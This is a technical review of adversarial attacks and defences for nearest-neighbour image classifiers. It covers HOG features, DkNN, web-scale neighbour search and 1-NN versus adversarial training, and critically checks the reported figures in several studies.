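HOG converts the image to greyscale and measures the strength and direction of the brightness change at each pixel. It then divides the image into square cells and adds up the strengths for each direction within each cell. A 64 × 64 image with cells of 8 × 8 pixels and six directions gives 64 cells and 384 numbers. Finally, HOG rescales these numbers within blocks of neighbouring cells to reduce the effect of contrast. One might expect such a coarse summary to discard the fine detail of an adversarial perturbation.

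Hsain and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64 × 64 and perturbed them with FGSM and with 10-step PGD, using steps of 2/255. These are the accuracies of a kNN classifier with *k* = 3 for all eight HOG settings:

| Cell width | Directions | Block width in cells | Budget | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 4/255 | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 4/255 | 52.5% | 33.6% | 38.6% |
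| 10 | 6 | 1 | 4/255 | 58.6% | 32.4% | 41.0% |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 4/255 | 64.7% | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 4/255 | 71.6% | 59.7% | 65.2% |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 4/255 | 55.2% | 32.9% | 39.0% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 4/255 | 55.8% | 24.7% | 34.7% |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 8/255 | 54.3% | 13.9% | 25.9% |

FGSM did more damage than PGD in every row. It also did more damage to a decision tree and two kinds of SVM, which brings the total to 32 out of 32 pairs of classical model and HOG setting. The same was true of a small neural network trained on the HOG features. On VGG16 itself, PGD did more damage, as is usual, with accuracy at about 18% under FGSM and 1% under PGD.

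HOG clearly did not filter out the perturbations. At a budget of 8/255, raising one pixel and lowering another changes the difference between them by 16 grey levels, which can easily exceed the contrast of real edges in a smooth patch of sky. If HOG rescales each cell separately, faint noise in a flat cell gets as much weight as a sharp outline elsewhere. This may be why wider blocks helped so much. Hsain and colleagues suggest instead that wider blocks average out fine-grained noise.

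The new study presents it as a new discovery about classical models that FGSM does more damage than PGD. This is less surprising given that Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that single-step attacks tended to transfer between networks better than iterative ones. In the new study, FGSM perturbations from VGG16 also lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image network, from 90% to 77%, while PGD perturbations lowered it only to 83%. The effect therefore isn't limited to nearest neighbours or hand-designed features.

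### Attacked images with a clean copy in the reference set

The kNN accuracies have a serious flaw because Hsain and colleagues perturbed the training images and used the clean versions of those images as the reference set. Each clean test image was therefore its own nearest neighbour, so one of its three votes was always for the right label. In cross-validation, which keeps the test images out of the reference set, the same kNN classifier had an accuracy of 26.9%, about half the 54.3% in the table.

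They argue that absolute accuracy is secondary because they are measuring the relative drop, but the stored copies distort the drop too. Accuracy on unfamiliar images would start at about 27%, and guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so an attack could remove only about 17 points before accuracy reached chance. The reported drop from 54.3% to 13.9% is about 40 points, so much of it must come from images that lost the help of their own copies.

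The stored copies also make the distance the features move more important. Whatever the direction, the features must move at least half the distance between the copy and another reference before that reference can be closer. The copies can't be the only reason for FGSM's advantage, because a linear SVM keeps none and still had lower accuracy under FGSM (17.7%) than under PGD (27.2%) at 8/255.

The 40 comparisons in which FGSM did better are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all of them use perturbations from one VGG16 network and 35 use the same perturbed images at 4/255. Hsain and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one source network and one data set, and did not repeat the runs with different random seeds.

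They report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between the original and perturbed images at 8/255, and take this as a sign that the changes are hard to see. This figure is far too low for that budget. If a typical pixel value is half the maximum, changing every value by 8/255 moves the image vector by about 6% of its length, so the cosine cannot be below 0.998. A cosine of 0.83 would require nearly black images, with typical values of about 12 out of 255 or less. Perhaps they compared HOG features instead of pixels, in which case the accuracies are unaffected. But if the perturbations were larger than stated, all the results reported at 8/255 are for a larger budget.

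### Overfitting to the source

Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD overfits because its repeated steps exploit high-level features that are specific to VGG16 and do not carry over to HOG, while a single step disturbs the edges more directly. If so, PGD would have a smaller cos θ on the target in the formula above.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes single-step attacks as underfitting the source network, the one used to compute the perturbation, because their linear approximation is inaccurate. It describes iterative attacks as overfitting that network. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) attacked Inception v3 with 1 to 10 steps at a budget of 16 grey levels. As the number of steps grew, plain iterative perturbations gradually became less successful against other networks, while those computed with momentum kept a high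 success rate.

Overfitting would explain this pattern, but so could the length of the perturbation, which can change with the number of steps. Iterative attacks often use a step size equal to the budget divided by the number of steps. With ten steps, a pixel reaches its limit only if all ten go in the same direction. If seven go up and three go down, it ends at 40% of the limit. FGSM always moves each pixel to its limit, except where clipping prevents it. Momentum makes the steps more consistent, which lengthens the perturbation, so the success of momentum fits both explanations.

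### The length of the perturbation

In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested how a perturbation's length affects its transfer to other models. They computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, for 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255. When they added more steps of the same size, the perturbations became longer and transferred better. With enough steps, the iterative attack transferred better than FGSM. If extra steps mainly caused overfitting, one would expect transfer to get worse.

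Length was strongly correlated with transfer in these experiments, but it was not the only factor. Zhang and colleagues point out that if it were, an iterative attack could never beat FGSM, which already produces the longest perturbations the budget allows. The sensor results support this. BIM took 50 steps of 0.01, exactly enough to reach the budget of 0.5, so its perturbations would normally have been shorter than FGSM's, but it still did more damage to kNN on two of the three data sets.

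The length of a perturbation also affects a neighbour vote only indirectly. If the features move at right angles to the line between references *a* and *b*, both squared distances change by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. With a linear encoder, extra length only multiplies the effect of a direction that is already somewhat right. HOG may be an exception, because edge strengths are never negative. Noise of almost any pattern adds edges to a flat cell, so a longer perturbation can distort the features even when its direction is poor.

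In the VGG16 results, with the same HOG settings, FGSM left kNN accuracy at 30.4% at 4/255 and 13.9% at 8/255. By rough linear interpolation, FGSM would match PGD's 25.9% at a budget of about 5.1/255. For length alone to explain why PGD was weaker at 8/255, its perturbations would have to be only about 64% as long as FGSM's.

That is very short, since even choosing every sign at random would give a little over 60% of the full length with a random start and ten steps of 2/255. PGD reduced VGG16's accuracy to 1%, so its signs can't have been that random, although many unimportant pixels may have moved back and forth. Length probably explains part of the gap, and a less suitable direction the rest, but Hsain and colleagues do not report the lengths, so the split is uncertain.

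How well FGSM does relative to BIM may also depend on how much the two models have in common. Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained one convolutional network on the Daily Log data and another on UCI, then tested perturbations made for the first network on the second. At a budget of 0.5, FGSM fooled the second network on 51.2% of samples and BIM on 33.4%. BIM had been the better attack on UCI when kNN and the source network were trained on the same data. One would expect this reversal if BIM's perturbations overfit the source network, but the networks in this test used raw sensor readings instead of the 45 statistics, so the two results are not directly comparable.

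### Neighbour votes over learned features

Results from nearest-neighbour votes on HOG features or raw pixels are a poor guide to votes on a modern encoder's features. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) proposes voting on a network's features because this can give relatively high accuracy while, it suggests, keeping the robustness of kNN. The head-aimed attacks on DkNN described earlier involved learned features, but they don't test overfitting because the source and target shared an encoder.

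For a vote over a separately trained encoder, AlexNet is probably a better guide than HOG, because its features also come from training on images. If so, accuracy should fall moderately, and whether FGSM or PGD transfers better should depend on the number and size of the steps. In the earlier MNIST control with LeNet5, BIM transferred better than FGSM, with steps that added up to four times the budget. PGD's steps in the VGG16 study added up to five times the smaller budget, yet PGD transferred less well than FGSM, so a large total step length does not guarantee that the iterative attack transfers better.

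### An experiment that separates direction from length

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the FGSM and PGD perturbations equal lengths. One way is to keep the signs of each finished PGD perturbation but push every pixel change out to exactly +ε or −ε. Another is to shrink the FGSM perturbation until it is as short as the original PGD one. The explanations predict different results:

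| Perturbation | If only length matters | If PGD overfits |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, pushed out to full length | As damaging as FGSM | Still less damaging than FGSM |
| FGSM, shrunk to PGD's length | No more damaging than PGD | Still more damaging than PGD |

Pushing every change to the limit also alters PGD's direction slightly, so the experimenter should check that the new images still fool the source network. Attacks under an l2 budget avoid this problem. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that BIM, like FGSM, has an l2 version. If both perturbations were rescaled to the same length, they would differ only in direction. For HOG, the lengths should match after the conversion to grey, because opposite changes to a pixel's red, green and blue values partly cancel.

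A third test would change every pixel by ε with a random sign, making the perturbation as large as FGSM's but giving it no useful direction. If this lowered the accuracy of a HOG-based vote nearly as much as FGSM does, FGSM's damage would come mostly from added noise, and the gradient from VGG16 would hardly matter.

All of these comparisons need several source networks, repeated training runs and test images that are not in the reference set. They should also include a nearest-neighbour vote over raw pixels and one over the features of a separately trained encoder. With raw pixels, the formula for the gap is exact for a fixed pair of references, so the experimenter can calculate cos θ for each attack and see how much of the difference comes from the direction of the perturbation.

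## Whether neighbour voting makes a model harder to fool

A fair comparison between a neighbour vote and a neural head requires an attack designed for each. Sitawarin and Wagner made such a comparison on MNIST in 2020, using the Carlini-Wagner attack on neural heads and their own hinge-loss attack on neighbour votes. They measured the average l2 length of the perturbations that changed the label.

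### Neural heads and votes on the same encoders

Sitawarin and Wagner used two small networks of the same design. They trained one normally and the other on PGD images with a budget of 3, presumably in l2, since no MNIST pixel can change by more than 1. On each network they tested the neural head, DkNN and a vote among five neighbours at the last convolutional layer. They also tested their own MNIST version of the method from *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019), which pools the features of three layers, compresses them to 64 numbers and uses 50 neighbours.

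The last column gives the Carlini-Wagner result for neural heads and the hinge-loss result for votes:

| Decision rule | Encoder training | Clean accuracy | Mean l2 length, 2019 attack | Mean l2 length, 2020 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural head | Normal | 98.78% | – | 1.40 |
| DkNN | Normal | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Vote at one layer | Normal | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Vote on pooled layers | Normal | 98.38% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
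| Vote on raw pixels | No encoder | 96.71% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Neural head | Adversarial | 96.47% | – | 2.83 |
| DkNN | Adversarial | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Vote at one layer | Adversarial | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Vote on pooled layers | Adversarial | 96.80% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

On the normally trained encoder, neighbour voting helped a little or not at all. Fooling DkNN took perturbations 26% longer than fooling the neural head. The single-layer vote took perturbations 9% longer, and the pooled vote 10% shorter. The 9% lead means little because hinge-loss perturbations were 11% longer than necessary in the exact test on raw pixels with *k* = 1, and an error of that size would account for the whole lead. DkNN's lead is more convincing, but the attack on DkNN chose its guides using only the first layer, so it may have missed shorter perturbations. Each average comes from only 100 images.

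Adversarial training had a much larger effect than neighbour voting. It doubled the perturbation needed to fool the neural head, from 1.40 to 2.83, and no vote matched that. Replacing the head of the adversarially trained network with a vote made it easier to fool, shortening the perturbation needed by 13% to 19%.

Voting worked best when it used a single layer of adversarially trained features. This classifier's clean accuracy was 98.71%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 98.78%, but fooling it took perturbations 65% larger. The vote recovered most of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training and kept much of the robustness. Sitawarin and Wagner did not test a neural head trained with a budget smaller than 3, which might offer the same compromise.

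The choice of attack changes the ranking. Under the 2019 attack, the pixel vote (3.32) and the single-layer vote on adversarially trained features (2.93) would have seemed more robust than the adversarially trained network, but under the 2020 attack they fell well below it. A better attack could lower the figures for votes again. The pixel vote's 2.19 looks particularly doubtful, because the 2019 calculation gave an exact average of 1.49 for *k* = 1 on MNIST.

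### An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10

Defences that work on MNIST, an easy dataset, often fail elsewhere. The ASK experiments on CIFAR-10 used a harder dataset, again with a separate attack for each classifier. On the adversarially trained VGG16 network described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that PGD at 8/255 reduced the neural head's accuracy to 31.7%, while the votes kept 35.1% to 41.0% under ASK. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the head of a ResNet-18 network kept 19.6%, while votes kept 34.4% at the third block, 26.7% at the fourth and 34.5% with both together.

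These results favour voting by 3 to 15 percentage points. But the head and the votes used different layers, and Wang and colleagues picked the third and fourth blocks because these had the highest robust accuracy. They say that the fifth block, which is closest to the head, is about as robust as the network's output. Voting on nearly the same features as the head therefore seems to have little advantage, and most of the lead probably comes from using earlier features. Training a linear head on the third or fourth block would test this.

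Adding layers to the vote soon stopped helping. With five neighbours, accuracy under attack rose from 36.7% with the fourth block alone to 41.0% with two blocks and 41.5% with three or four, then fell to 40.1% with all five. DkNN is designed on the assumption that an attacker will struggle to fool every layer at once, but here the attack succeeded about as often against five blocks as against two.

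Adding neighbours did not help either when the attacker knew how many there were. For votes among 15, 35, 55 and 75 neighbours at two blocks, accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 40.8% when the attack used the same number. A 75-neighbour vote reached 46.8% against an attack designed for 15. The extra six points came from the attacker not knowing the number of neighbours. This protection is weak because an attacker can try several values.

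### Training against a neighbour-aimed attack

Wang and colleagues also used the ASK loss as a defence. For each training batch, they made one set of perturbed images by raising the head's cross-entropy and another by raising the ASK loss at the fourth block. They then updated the weights to lower both losses. This trains the encoder to keep a perturbed image close to references from its own class. To save computation, they took the references from a sampled batch instead of searching the whole training set.

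They compared this with ordinary adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus an older soft nearest-neighbour loss that also groups features by class. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255, under PGD for the head and ASK for the votes:

| Classifier | Adversarial training | With soft nearest-neighbour loss | With ASK loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural head | 31.7% | 30.9% | 40.4% |
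| Vote at the third block | 35.1% | 38.3% | 42.7% |
| Vote at the fourth block | 36.7% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| Vote at both blocks | 41.0% | 41.9% | 45.9% |

The ASK loss improved the neural head by 8.7 points, more than it improved any of the votes. The fourth-block vote's lead over the head shrank from 5.1 to 3.2 points, and from 7.1 to 0.7 on Imagenette. Neighbours were therefore at least as useful for training the encoder as for choosing the label. The older loss improved the votes by up to five points but did not improve the head, so improving neighbourhoods does not always produce a better head.

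The defence also appears to work against losses it was not trained on. The head improved under PGD, which used cross-entropy. The fourth-block vote's accuracy rose under the two older neighbour attacks, from 50.5% to 53.4% against AdvKNN and from 50.8% to 68.1% against the sigmoid loss. Running the ASK attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the vote's accuracy only from 43.6% to 42.9%.

The gain from the ASK loss depends on the training method it is added to. Wang and colleagues combined it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. At a budget of 8/255, this improved the third-block vote by only 0.7 points, the fourth-block vote by 6.3 and the combined vote by 7.0.

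### Fifty billion reference images

A larger reference set might also help undo the perturbation. Dubey and colleagues hypothesized that a perturbation moves an image away from the set of images that a camera could have produced, so replacing the attacked image with its nearest natural images should remove the perturbation. They tested this on ImageNet with up to 50 billion images from a social media site.

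The method differs from an ordinary kNN vote because most of its reference images have no class labels. A ResNet-50 classifies every reference image in advance, and the method stores the resulting softmax probabilities. For a new image, it finds the 50 nearest references in the network's feature space and averages their stored probabilities, giving more weight to references that the network classified confidently. The network's classification head still supplies the labels, but for the neighbours instead of the attacked image.

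Dubey and colleagues used 10-step PGD and limited the perturbation's l2 length to 6% of the image's own length. For an image whose typical pixel value is half the maximum, this is about as long as a change of 8/255 to every value. They computed the perturbations either on the same ResNet-50 or on a smaller ResNet-18, in both cases without using the neighbours:

| Reference set | Clean | Attack computed on ResNet-50 | Attack computed on ResNet-18 |
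|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion images chosen at random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |
| 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |

Much of the benefit of a web-scale reference set comes from better clean accuracy. Under the ResNet-50 attack, the method kept 61% of its clean accuracy with ImageNet references and only modestly more, 68%, with a billion hashtagged images. The difference was larger for perturbations transferred from ResNet-18, where it kept 66% with ImageNet and 86% with the hashtagged images.

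Relevance seems to have mattered more than size, since one billion selected images did better than 50 billion random ones. This comparison is imperfect because the features for the larger set had to be compressed more heavily. When Dubey and colleagues compared selected sets of 100 million and one billion images, the larger one was consistently better.

They also found that features from late layers generally gave higher accuracy, but accuracy with features from early layers fell less as the perturbation grew. That agrees with the DkNN results, in which the first layers kept more neighbours from the true class.

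Dubey and colleagues designed two attacks on the neighbour search and report that their defences "break in pure white-box settings", where the attacker knows everything about the defence. The defences stayed effective when the attacker knew the network and its weights but had only a comparatively small image collection. The protection therefore came from keeping the reference set secret and making it too large to copy, rather than from neighbour voting itself. This may be realistic for a company with billions of private images. Sitawarin and Wagner's MNIST result of 1.26 does not show whether neighbour voting helps with web-scale sets, as they acknowledge, because they never tested the method on ImageNet.

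In all of these experiments on learned features, the encoder was trained on class labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about votes on self-supervised or image-text embeddings, which researchers now use far more often. Neighbour-aimed attacks can still work on such encoders, because matching a guide image's features requires no labels and no neural head. Their clean neighbour accuracy can also be much lower than that of a linear head, as in the ImageNet results of Tandon and colleagues, where the gap was 8 to 14 points. A vote on those features would have to lose considerably less accuracy under attack than the linear head to match it.

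### Rejecting images with unusual neighbours

A classifier could also use DkNN's credibility score to withhold a prediction when an image's neighbours disagree. The score is the fraction of held-out images whose neighbours disagree at least as much as the new image's neighbours do. If only 30 of 750 held-out images meet that condition, the new image's credibility is 0.04.

The credibility score works well on images that belong to none of the classes. When Papernot and McDaniel gave their MNIST classifier pictures of letters, the average credibility was 6%, compared with an average softmax confidence of 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 9% and 31%. When DkNN disagreed with a test image's official label with high credibility, the label was sometimes wrong or the digit ambiguous.

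Results were similar for FGSM images of traffic signs. Unlike the softmax confidence, DkNN's credibility was below 0.5 for most attacked images and tended to be high only when DkNN recovered the true label. But the attacker aimed those perturbations at the neural head and did not try to make the neighbours agree.

Because of how credibility is defined, rejecting images with low credibility also rejects some clean ones. Clean test images should be about as unusual as the held-out ones, so a threshold of 0.1 can be expected to reject up to about 10% of them. This is consistent with the drop in accuracy to 91.15% that Sitawarin and Wagner measured on clean MNIST images in 2019. Accuracy would probably drop more on SVHN and the traffic signs, where more clean images have low credibility.

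The share of adversarial images that passed the threshold rose from 28% at an l-infinity budget of 0.2 to 43% at 0.3. If these shares refer to images that fooled DkNN, about 23% of all attacked images caused an undetected error at the smaller budget, compared with 83% without a threshold. This is an improvement, but it comes with a large drawback for a task on which ordinary classifiers have an error rate of about 1%.

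The attacker can also aim for high credibility. With an l2 length of about 3.4, the 2019 attack left DkNN with 0.6% accuracy and gave its adversarial images an average credibility of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for clean images. In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner changed the stopping rule so that their attack accepted an image only when enough neighbours belonged to the wrong class:

| Requirement | Mean l2 length |
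|---|---|
| Wrong label only | 1.75 |
| Wrong label and credibility of at least 0.275 | 3.39 |
| Wrong label and credibility of 1 | 4.03 |

Requiring even moderate credibility nearly doubled the perturbation, to 3.39, making it clearly visible and giving the digit features of the wrong class. This is the strongest evidence for neighbour voting on MNIST, since the adversarially trained network's figure was 2.83. But the comparison isn't fair, because a credibility threshold of 0.275 could reject a substantial share of clean images, and the network was not allowed to reject any. Sitawarin and Wagner add that a better choice of guides might weaken the result.

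Caution is reasonable because a later attack was far more successful than the one in DkNN's first test against an informed attacker. In that test, Papernot and McDaniel's guide-matching attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, and they argued that the successful perturbations had changed what the images showed. A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner's attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to zero at the same budget.

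### 1-NN on pixels against adversarial training

Hagai and Weiss make the most ambitious case for nearest neighbours. They turned CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST into 135 tasks with two classes each, such as dog against frog, and compared 1-NN on raw pixels with TRADES. For each task, they chose the TRADES settings that gave the best l-infinity accuracy. They also trained a version on both l-infinity and l2 perturbations. These are average accuracies on test images:

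| Tasks | Perturbation | 1-NN | TRADES, l-infinity | TRADES, both norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 75.1% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 58.8% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 1.74 | 53.0% | 27.9% | 28.6% |
| MNIST | None | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.3 | 79.4% | 97.1% | 5.8% |
| MNIST | l2, 8.4 | 85.4% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 97.4% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
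| Fashion-MNIST | l-infinity, 0.3 | 72.7% | 79.1% | 3.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | l2, 8.4 | 71.2% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

TRADES did better in the l-infinity norm it was trained for, and 1-NN did much better in l2. 1-NN had the better average across the two norms on all three datasets, by 56% to 51% on CIFAR-10. Hagai and Weiss conclude that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training, whereas 1-NN resists small perturbations of any kind. Preparing 1-NN for one CIFAR-10 task took a third of a second, while training TRADES took about two hours.

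The CIFAR-10 comparison is not good evidence that 1-NN is both accurate and robust. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "dog" gets 50% accuracy under every attack, because no perturbation can change its answer. 1-NN barely beat that in l2, with 53.0%, and its clean accuracy was only 75.1%. TRADES scored far below 50% in l2, so its weakness there is real.

The l2 budgets are also unusually large. Hagai and Weiss set each one to the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by the full l-infinity limit. An l2 budget of 1.74 allows every perturbation within the l-infinity budget of 8/255, plus much more concentrated changes. Hagai and Weiss call these perturbations only slightly different from the training ones, although 1.74 is far above the usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10. They checked by eye that CIFAR-10 images kept their category at this size.

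The budget is harder to justify on MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner found that l2 perturbations of 3.4 already gave digits features of another class, so at 8.4 the original label may no longer be correct. TRADES with both norms could also have done so badly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST because it trained the model to give the same label to images of different things.

The MNIST figures for 1-NN can't all be correct either. Every perturbation within an l-infinity budget of 0.3 has an l2 length of at most 8.4, so accuracy under the l2 attack cannot be higher than under the l-infinity attack on the same images. Yet reported accuracy is 85.4% under the l2 attack and 79.4% under the l-infinity attack. Hagai and Weiss say robust accuracy can be calculated exactly for 1-NN, but unless the two tests used different images or scales, the l2 calculation must have missed some adversarial examples.

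Other exact results suggest that it missed a great many. If 85.4% of images resisted every perturbation up to 8.4, the average smallest perturbation would be at least 7.2. Sitawarin and Wagner's exact calculation gave an average of 2.48 for 3s against 5s, and calculations by Wang, Liu and colleagues gave at most 2.49 for 0s against 8s. These are only two of the 45 pairs of digits, but a threefold difference is too large to attribute to the choice of pair. The l2 results for MNIST therefore deserve little weight, and those for the other datasets may be too high as well.

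Hagai and Weiss also compared 1-NN with 69 CIFAR-10 models trained for l-infinity robustness, taken from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. 1-NN did better than almost all of them under the l2 attack, and under the l-infinity attack on training images. The training-image result follows largely from each stored image being its own nearest neighbour. Pixel-based 1-NN has no such advantage on test images under the l-infinity attack, where the best of these models exceed 70% accuracy.

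Hagai and Weiss's robustness guarantee, described earlier, assumes that the classes are separated. They defend this assumption by noting that researchers choose budgets too small to change an image's true label. That is plausible for natural photographs, but the guarantee for new images also needs very dense references, and the clean accuracy of 75.1% indicates that 10,000 photographs are far too few. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend pixel-based 1-NN for image classification and suggest looking for better feature spaces instead. Any guarantee for pixels would then depend on the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

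### How many neighbours the theory requires

When classes overlap, more data can make a vote among a few neighbours less robust. This follows from the limit result for fixed *k* mentioned earlier, which Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) proved in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*.

Chance produces small pockets of unusual labels. If 10% of the references in a region have the minority label, the probability that at least three of five neighbours have it is about 0.9%. That hardly affects accuracy, but among 1,000 separate groups of five nearby references, about nine will have a minority-label majority. An attacker only needs to reach one of them, and the nearest one gets closer as references become denser.

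A much larger *k* averages out these pockets. If *k* grows at the rate given earlier, √(*dn* log *n*) for *n* references in *d* dimensions, the vote becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always chooses the most probable label. For raw CIFAR-10 pixels, this suggests a *k* of about 41,000 with 50,000 references, again ignoring the constant. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call such values too high to use in practice. They proved that this many neighbours is enough, but left open whether fewer would do.

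Robust 1-NN is a practical alternative that removes some of the reference points. It keeps those whose labels confidently agree with their surroundings, then discards as few of the others as possible while ensuring that points with different labels are far apart. On two small datasets with few dimensions, it was more accurate under attack than standard 1-NN at every perturbation size tested. On MNIST 1s and 7s, it was slightly less accurate for small perturbations and more accurate for large ones. In these tests, FGSM on a smooth kernel classifier was generally a weaker attack than moving each image straight towards the nearest reference point with the other label.

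Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, explain more precisely why smoothing helps. They measure a classifier's excess error under attack, which is its error under attack minus the lowest error possible without one. Let *E* be its excess error without an attack, and let *B* be the probability that an input lies within the attack radius *r* of a point with a different predicted label. They prove that the excess error under attack is always between (*E* + *B*)/2 and *E* + *B*. If *E* is 3% and *B* is 10%, for example, the excess is between 6.5% and 13%. A classifier whose boundary is jagged, with many small pockets, can have a low *E* but a high *B*.

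Their classifier fits a simple curve to the labels within a small region, whose width is called the bandwidth. Increasing the bandwidth has much the same effect as increasing *k*. When the label probability varies at a limited rate, the bandwidth should be at least of order √*r*, whereas predicting a continuous quantity under attack requires only order *r*. For *r* = 0.01 on data scaled from 0 to 1, these bandwidths are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. In two dimensions, the larger region contains about 100 times as many references.

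This is hard to apply to image features. The bandwidth must also be at least of order *n*^(−1/(*d* + 2)) to control ordinary sampling error. For 50,000 references and 64 features, that is already 0.85, which covers most of the range in every dimension, so the attack adds no further requirement. The theory is more informative for data with few dimensions.

Smoothing against attacks can also reduce clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues prove that for some attack sizes, no classifier achieves the best possible rates for both clean and attacked data. In one of their examples, requiring the best clean rate multiplies the excess error under attack by a factor of order *n*^(1/24), where *n* is the number of references. This factor grows very slowly, and *n*^(1/24) is only about 1.6 for 50,000 references.

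They also compared five methods on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and three features, repeating the test over 100 random splits. Nearest-neighbour methods ought to do relatively well with so few dimensions. The table gives the error rate averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08:

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Local polynomial classifier of Zhang and colleagues | 6.4% |
| Neural network trained on PGD examples | 6.8% |
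| Neural network trained with TRADES | 7.0% |
| kNN with pruned references | 8.9% |
| Robust 1-NN | 9.6% |

Both nearest-neighbour methods had higher error than the other three at every radius, even though their reference examples had been pruned to resist attacks. The best method also uses nearby examples, but it smooths over them, with a bandwidth chosen by measuring error under attack on held-out data.
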